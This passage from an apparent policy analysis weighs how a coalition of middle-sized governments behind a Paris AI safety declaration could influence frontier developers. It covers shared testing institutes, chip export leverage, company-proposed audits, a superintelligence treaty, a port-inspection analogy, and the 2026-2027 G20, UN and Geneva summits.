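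The coalition's testing expertise is easier to use. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In October, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, with plans for compatible standards and regular exchanges on dangerous capabilities (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between their testing bodies (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). That could be useful because Norway belongs to neither the EU nor the Network. But much of the language in both agreements is exploratory, and British expertise is much less useful without early access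 to models.

Chip-making equipment is the coalition's most powerful source of leverage and probably the least usable. The Netherlands has ASML, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings used with its machines. In 2023 both countries restricted exports of chip-making equipment, mainly to China, after American pressure. Using similar restrictions against American AI companies would first hurt the chipmakers that supply them, especially in Taiwan, and would not affect chips already in data centres. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources from California.

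The members have many excellent researchers, but they can move. Britain's main source of leverage is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, so British law can reach part of a frontier developer. But Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, could move sensitive work elsewhere if the rules became too burdensome.

France brought leading American developers into an agreement that their own government had not signed. Direct agreements like this may be the coalition's best tool as long as the US government tolerates them, which it reportedly did not do in September.

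The companies have since asked for stricter rules than those in the Paris text. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes several appeals on 30 November. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor. He also suggested letting government block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

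Amodei addressed his proposals to Congress because only a law could bind every American developer. But Britain could ask OpenAI to demonstrate its safeguards to the AI Security Institute without waiting for Congress. It would be awkward for OpenAI to refuse after such an appeal.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. The Paris group faces the same risk, because its corporate signatories may help design tests that smaller rivals later have to pass. Exempting small companies would reduce their burden, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially downloadable ones that users can alter.

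### From shared testing to a treaty

The most modest proposal, from Prime Minister Andy Burnham, is to open the British institute's expertise to other countries. Members could begin by repeating one another's tests on open models. This would let a ministry in Sierra Leone or Bahrain check a model before using it, though it would not directly restrain any developer.

A more ambitious plan is for middle-sized countries to build advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Bengio and researchers at several Canadian and European institutions, calls for pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). The members would then have a developer they could regulate and would depend less on American permission. But they would need a lot of money to keep up, and a new competitor might push other developers to go faster.

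The most ambitious option is a treaty. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) argued that Britain should lead negotiations on an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, and should also ban it at home, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. Without the United States and China, the treaty's members would mostly be banning work that none of their companies is close to completing. In the earlier example of five states, a strict coalition achieved almost nothing when the state outside it produced nearly all the hazard.

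The main objection to every middle-power plan is that most frontier developers train their models outside the members' jurisdiction, and the American government can cut off access to those models. One reasonable reply comes from shipping. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European governments wanted safer ships, but many owners registered their vessels in distant countries with weak enforcement. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed a memorandum in Paris. They agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited their ports and to share the results, and they could detain unsafe ones. The memorandum was not a treaty, yet governments in other regions copied it.

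The inspectors could act without authority over the shipowners' home countries because the ships came to them. AI companies also need customers, so governments could require a test before a hospital or tax office uses a model. But port inspectors enforced existing conventions and could board a ship, whereas a model can stay on American servers while people in Paris use it. Harm from an accident during training could also spread even if no one sold the model. Market rules would therefore help more with the risks of deployed models than with the risks of developing them.

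Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed putting the main testing body where the developers are. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers under government oversight. Developers would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests before selling in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI broadly supported the idea in July.

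An American body would solve much of the jurisdiction problem for American companies, but it could compel Chinese companies only if they wanted to sell in the United States. Critics worry that Washington would still decide who gets the models. The Paris governments could reduce this risk by asking the body to use a testing method they helped write and to share its results with them. They would then influence the tests but not control releases. That is probably close to the most they can achieve while the American government opposes international rules.

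### The openings ahead

G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. Before then, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A joint G20 statement on AI safety is unlikely, because only four of the nine Paris governments belong to the group and the host, President Trump, told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme for controlling AI. The Paris declaration would start to become a precedent if the British draft built on its promise of comparable test results and a G20 government outside the Paris group, such as Germany or South Korea, agreed to try the method.

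The UN Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when governments will negotiate "common understandings". The public repository has the best chance of support there, because many governments put capacity first and could use its tools at little cost. If the common understandings encouraged all UN members to use and contribute to the repository, an idea from nine governments would reach nearly every state. The signatories would have to build it first, and they have about five months to do so.

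Companies will be easier to reach at the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June. The Swiss hosts could make the shutdown clause a commitment for every attending developer and require each to report when it last tested its shutdown mechanism. Google's acceptance would be the clearest sign of success. Google would struggle to explain a refusal because Hassabis has already endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI.

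Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" that covers human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. The first three overlap heavily with the Paris commitments. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he has admitted the world can't wait until November 2027 to act.

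His model is the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Within months, G20 leaders had also turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system but isn't based on a treaty. But the United States and China both wanted to stop that crisis from spreading. The Paris signatories promised only to explore an AI incident mechanism, so the result to watch for in Manchester is a mechanism with named contacts and a common definition of an incident. Britain may not need every G20 member's consent, since the group adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. A compact adopted that way could still link many governments, but it would not oblige the American government to report anything.
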